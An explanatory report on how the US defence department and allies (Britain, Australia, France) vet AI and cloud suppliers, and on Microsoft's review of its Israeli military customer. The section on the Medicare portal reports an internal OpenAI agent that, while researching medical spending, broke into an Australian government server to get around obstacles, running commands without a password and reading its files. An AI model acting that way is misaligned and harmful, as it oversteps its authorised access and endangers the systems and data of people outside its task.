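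DoD now relies on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", according to its chief information officer's website. Companies still have to meet the 110 requirements, submit their scores and report incidents (McGuireWoods, 2026). In most cases, though, DoD again has only the companies' word that they do so.

DoD justified the pause on grounds of cost, citing a Small Business Administration estimate that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it may assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, outside checking accounts for only about a third of the larger sum. Much of the rest is probably the cost of security measures that the contracts already required, and a company can avoid that cost by claiming a score it hasn't earned.

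Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, made a better argument in September. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment checks a company at one point in time. She is right that a company can pass in March and neglect its systems by June. But self-assessment has the same weakness, and it also tempts companies to overstate their security.

DoD has not announced a replacement. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that DoD's reform task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. The pause was still in force on 18 November, when a small contractor told a House hearing that the task force had concluded that marking sensitive information more clearly would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

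Some large contractors may keep the outside checks going without DoD. In a summer survey by the assessment firm Redspin, only 23% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, and 78% of all companies surveyed said they were continuing towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care about certification were probably more likely to answer.

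### What carries over to AI

The most direct warning is that officials in the 2023 audit did not get through their cloud providers' files, even though they were not working to Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days. An official approving the analyst's summarising tool would have to read the cloud provider's file, perhaps a separate one for the platform that runs the model, and then whatever the vendor supplies about the model itself.

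Microsoft's security plan also shows how an agency should read an AI vendor's assurances. Suppose a vendor writes that authorized staff review flagged prompts "only to the extent necessary". That could be true even if a reviewer at a staffing firm abroad reads whole documents. The agency has to ask who employs the reviewers, where they work and how much of a prompt they see.

GenAI.mil could create the same pressure as GCC High, because DoD would find it hard to withdraw a tool that large numbers of staff use every day. Having several vendors helps, because if a review found a serious fault in Gemini, many users could move to ChatGPT without waiting for a new approval. DoD replaced Claude on classified systems, which suggests that it can drop even a deeply embedded model, though the change took months and senior officials badly wanted it.

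The main obstacle to CMMC hardly applies to frontier AI. DoD could not find enough assessors for tens of thousands of companies, many of them too small to afford the process. DoD buys frontier models from fewer than ten companies, most of them rich, so its own assessors could visit each one, as DoD had planned for Level 3. The law firm Crowell expected DoD to enforce its new AI security framework partly through CMMC. That would now mean mostly self-assessment unless DoD made an exception.

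Cloud assessors work from a long written list of requirements, but there is no agreed equivalent for assessing how well a model summarises intelligence. However, an agency can catch a false claim about accuracy more easily than one about encryption, because it can give the model the agency's own documents and read the answers.

It has no such test for the way a vendor trained the model. Like FedRAMP's reviewers, officials would be asking the company to document a system they cannot inspect themselves. Two people who had worked on Microsoft's government cloud services told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map those services. An AI vendor may have just as much trouble saying where all of its training data came from.

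## How do other governments vet AI suppliers?

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires staff to document the origin of all the data used to train and test an AI system, partly to rule out "adversarially introduced vulnerabilities". No company could fully document those origins for a model trained on hundreds of billions of words of web text.

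Many US allies buy AI from the same few American companies as DoD and face the same problem in vetting them. They usually have less bargaining power than DoD and can't run background checks on the companies' managers.

### Britain's directive

JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive, applies to every British defence project that includes AI. Suppliers must show that they have the skills to deliver a product reliable enough for its purpose. A contractor that builds on another company's software, such as one selling the ministry a summarising tool built on ChatGPT, must also give "compelling arguments" that using that software hasn't made the product less trustworthy. If the evidence falls short, the ministry's own team may have to provide what is missing. The directive is weaker on access to a vendor's data and algorithms, which contracts only "should consider".

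Unlike a cloud authorization, JSP 936 also requires tests of how the AI behaves. For a tool that summarises missile reports, the team would define its purpose, including the languages, lengths and kinds of document it will handle. The team would then have to test the tool across that range and show that it behaves safely when given a document of another kind. After an update, the team must repeat the old tests and run new ones, because retraining can make a model lose abilities. Testers may be able to argue that the tool is acceptable if it is no riskier than the people it replaces.

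The level of approval depends on the ethical risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Minor or moderate risks are approved within the organisation running the project, and major risks go to a defence-wide committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. For AI developed abroad, the buying organisation's "responsible AI senior officer" must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy.

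All of these checks happen inside the ministry. Its main organisations send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence, but the directive doesn't require them to publish it. The public gets general progress reports such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). According to the UK Defence Journal, that report records that every major organisation has appointed its responsible officer.

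It is unclear how closely projects follow the directive. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that can't yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to get there. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that the ministry still has to become an "intelligent customer" of AI, and that Britain needs a larger market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms.

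The ministry has also written a guide for industry. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the ministry's system cards as a "single source of truth" about the risks of a whole system, including the deployed model. These cards describe what the ministry uses, so they could avoid the mismatch between a vendor's public card and a government variant such as Claude Gov.

The AI Security Institute, a separate civilian body, mostly publishes tests of dangerous abilities, as CAISI does, so its work can't replace the ministry's own trial of a summarising tool.

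NATO could in principle save its members from repeating one another's checks. In November 2024 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, according to the British directive. The British ministry still described technical and ethical compatibility between allies as "a live discussion".

### Australia's independent assessors

Australia relies more on outside assessors. Cloud services for government systems up to SECRET need an assessment by someone endorsed under a programme called IRAP, according to *IRAP policy and procedures* (2020, last updated June 2026) from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The assessors are private specialists who must be Australian citizens, hold a security clearance, have at least five years' relevant experience and pass an exam.

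An assessor examines whether a system's security controls work, then writes a report and a matrix listing each control. A government official uses both to decide whether to accept the risk. The assessor cannot approve anything, and IDM's *Understanding the Information Security Registered Assessors Program (IRAP)* reports that the cyber agency called it inaccurate for companies to advertise "IRAP certification".

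In Australia, as in the United States, the cloud company can hire its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please it. Australia has some safeguards. Assessors must declare conflicts of interest at least seven business days before they start, and they may not sign a confidentiality agreement that would keep the report from the directorate. The directorate reviews reports for quality, sees every report by a new assessor and can expel assessors whose work stays poor, but it does not repeat the inspection.

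The directorate publishes a list of assessors but not of the services they have assessed. Customers get the assessment reports from the vendors. AWS (2026) made its latest report available through a customer portal and said 167 of its services had been assessed at PROTECTED, the level below SECRET. The assessments cover the security of the service and would not show whether a model garbles a report.

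Australia's rules on AI are looser for routine information, which it labels OFFICIAL. The Department of Home Affairs' *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* lets agencies use products from OpenAI, Anthropic or a certified hosting provider, such as Google or Microsoft, without assessing foreign ownership or influence themselves. The department has already given that assurance, though its summary doesn't explain what it checked. Agencies must first assess any other provider, including xAI if they want Grok directly from the company.

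The law firm Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* notes that the permission covers OFFICIAL information but not information marked "OFFICIAL: Sensitive" or higher. Agencies must still authorize the tool in the usual way. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended red teaming AI agents, monitoring their decisions and gradually increasing what they may do alone.

### The Medicare portal

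None of these checks covered the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and Australia had not bought it.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

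OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of records of agents' training and test runs. It told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an address the public uses to report security flaws. Government staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email.

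If OpenAI had held government data under the American GSA clause, it would have had to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, but no such contract applied. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had been trying to "come up with a standard to apply". He also said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't known about the breach when he met Australia's defence minister in early September, although others in the company had.

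The government had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

On 10 November the government announced plans for a regulator and binding rules for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 but has not settled which companies the rules would cover or when they would start.

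Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By contrast, companies volunteer under the American framework of June 2026. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find enough capable testers. The government published the 18 recommendations from its review of the breach but not the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

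The planned evaluations might catch an agent that breaks in to get around obstacles, provided testers track its steps. Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, recommended this in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). But testers usually receive a model close to release, and this agent was running inside the company. The duty to report incidents would probably have made more difference in this case.

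### When Microsoft investigated a military customer

Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. Employees and the public raised concerns that the Israeli military was using these products to harm people in Gaza. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the military had done so or had breached the company's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

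Microsoft admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or see into the cloud services that the Israeli government bought from other providers.

On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit kept the calls in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed them with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. The data was on Microsoft's own machines, so neither of the company's blind spots explains why its first review missed this.

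Microsoft probably had not looked at the data. On 15 August it opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation and had not done so in this one. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

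Those records supported parts of The Guardian's report by showing that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. Records like these can show that a customer is storing an unusual amount of audio-sized data and running AI services, but not whose voices are in the recordings. That information came from the newspaper's sources. Smith thanked The Guardian and said some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

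On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions belonging to a unit in the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

The cut-off may have come too late to matter much to the unit. According to a Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft enforced its own terms, but there is no sign that this ended the surveillance.

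The case is relevant to OpenAI's argument that running its models only in the cloud lets it verify how DoD uses them. Microsoft also ran the cloud, but it couldn't check how customers used it because it had promised not to read their data. OpenAI's filters scan prompts automatically, so OpenAI may notice more, though not necessarily where an officer's data came from.

### France's domestic supplier

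Other governments could instead conclude from the Israeli case that an American company can switch off a foreign military's service on its own judgment. France had begun to reduce that risk before the case arose. In March 2025 its defence AI agency, AMIAD, signed an accord with the Paris company Mistral AI, and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces described its aim as leadership and technological sovereignty.

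A three-year framework agreement between France's armed forces ministry and Mistral AI followed in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* (2026). It covers the armed forces and related public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission. AMIAD, which answers to the minister, oversees the agreement. According to Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies".

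If Mistral has no access to the French machines, this arrangement removes several of the problems that DoD and its vendors argue about. French authorities can also investigate the company directly.

In public, France has mostly emphasized who controls the technology. French control does less to establish that the models are good, since poisoned text on the web can reach a French developer as easily as an American one. AMIAD does not appear to have published test results for Mistral's models or the evidence that the company had to supply.

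### How much depends on American companies

| | What the vendor must supply | Who verifies it | Tests of the model's behaviour | Reliance on foreign vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Proof of competence, documented data origins and arguments for any third-party software | The defence ministry's own staff | Required, with results kept internal | High for frontier models, since only the developer has the training records |
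| Australia | An assessor's report and control matrix for cloud services up to SECRET | Private assessors supervised by the signals directorate | Planned from 2027 for frontier models | High, with agencies relying on a central decision about OpenAI and Anthropic |
| France | Products that can run on French infrastructure, with other requirements largely unpublished | The defence AI agency | Not publicly documented | Low for Mistral's products |

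The British and Australian rules call for buyers to do their own assessments and don't treat an American approval as a substitute. Relying on one would also be difficult. For example, if Australia copied DoD's ban on most foreigners handling sensitive cloud data, it would have to bar Microsoft's American engineers from that work.

Allies also can't easily use American findings about a model, because few are public. Britain sees more of them than most allies do, because its AI Security Institute tests some models jointly with CAISI.

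Allies do not automatically follow American decisions about a company. Three months after DoD named Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Australian Signals Directorate welcomed access to the company's restricted Mythos Preview model, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*.

That access depended on Anthropic, which had first offered the model only to the American and British governments and about 50 mainly American organisations. France was reportedly one of the countries added along with Australia, so even a government with a domestic AI supplier wanted an American model to find security flaws.

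The US government can intervene as well, as it did in June when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. It isn't clear whether Australian agencies lost access. JSP 936 tells British buyers to assess foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models, so that the ministry can keep maintaining and using what it buys. The US government would find it much harder to take back model weights on a British server than to cut off access to an American cloud, but the ministry would still need the American company for the next version.
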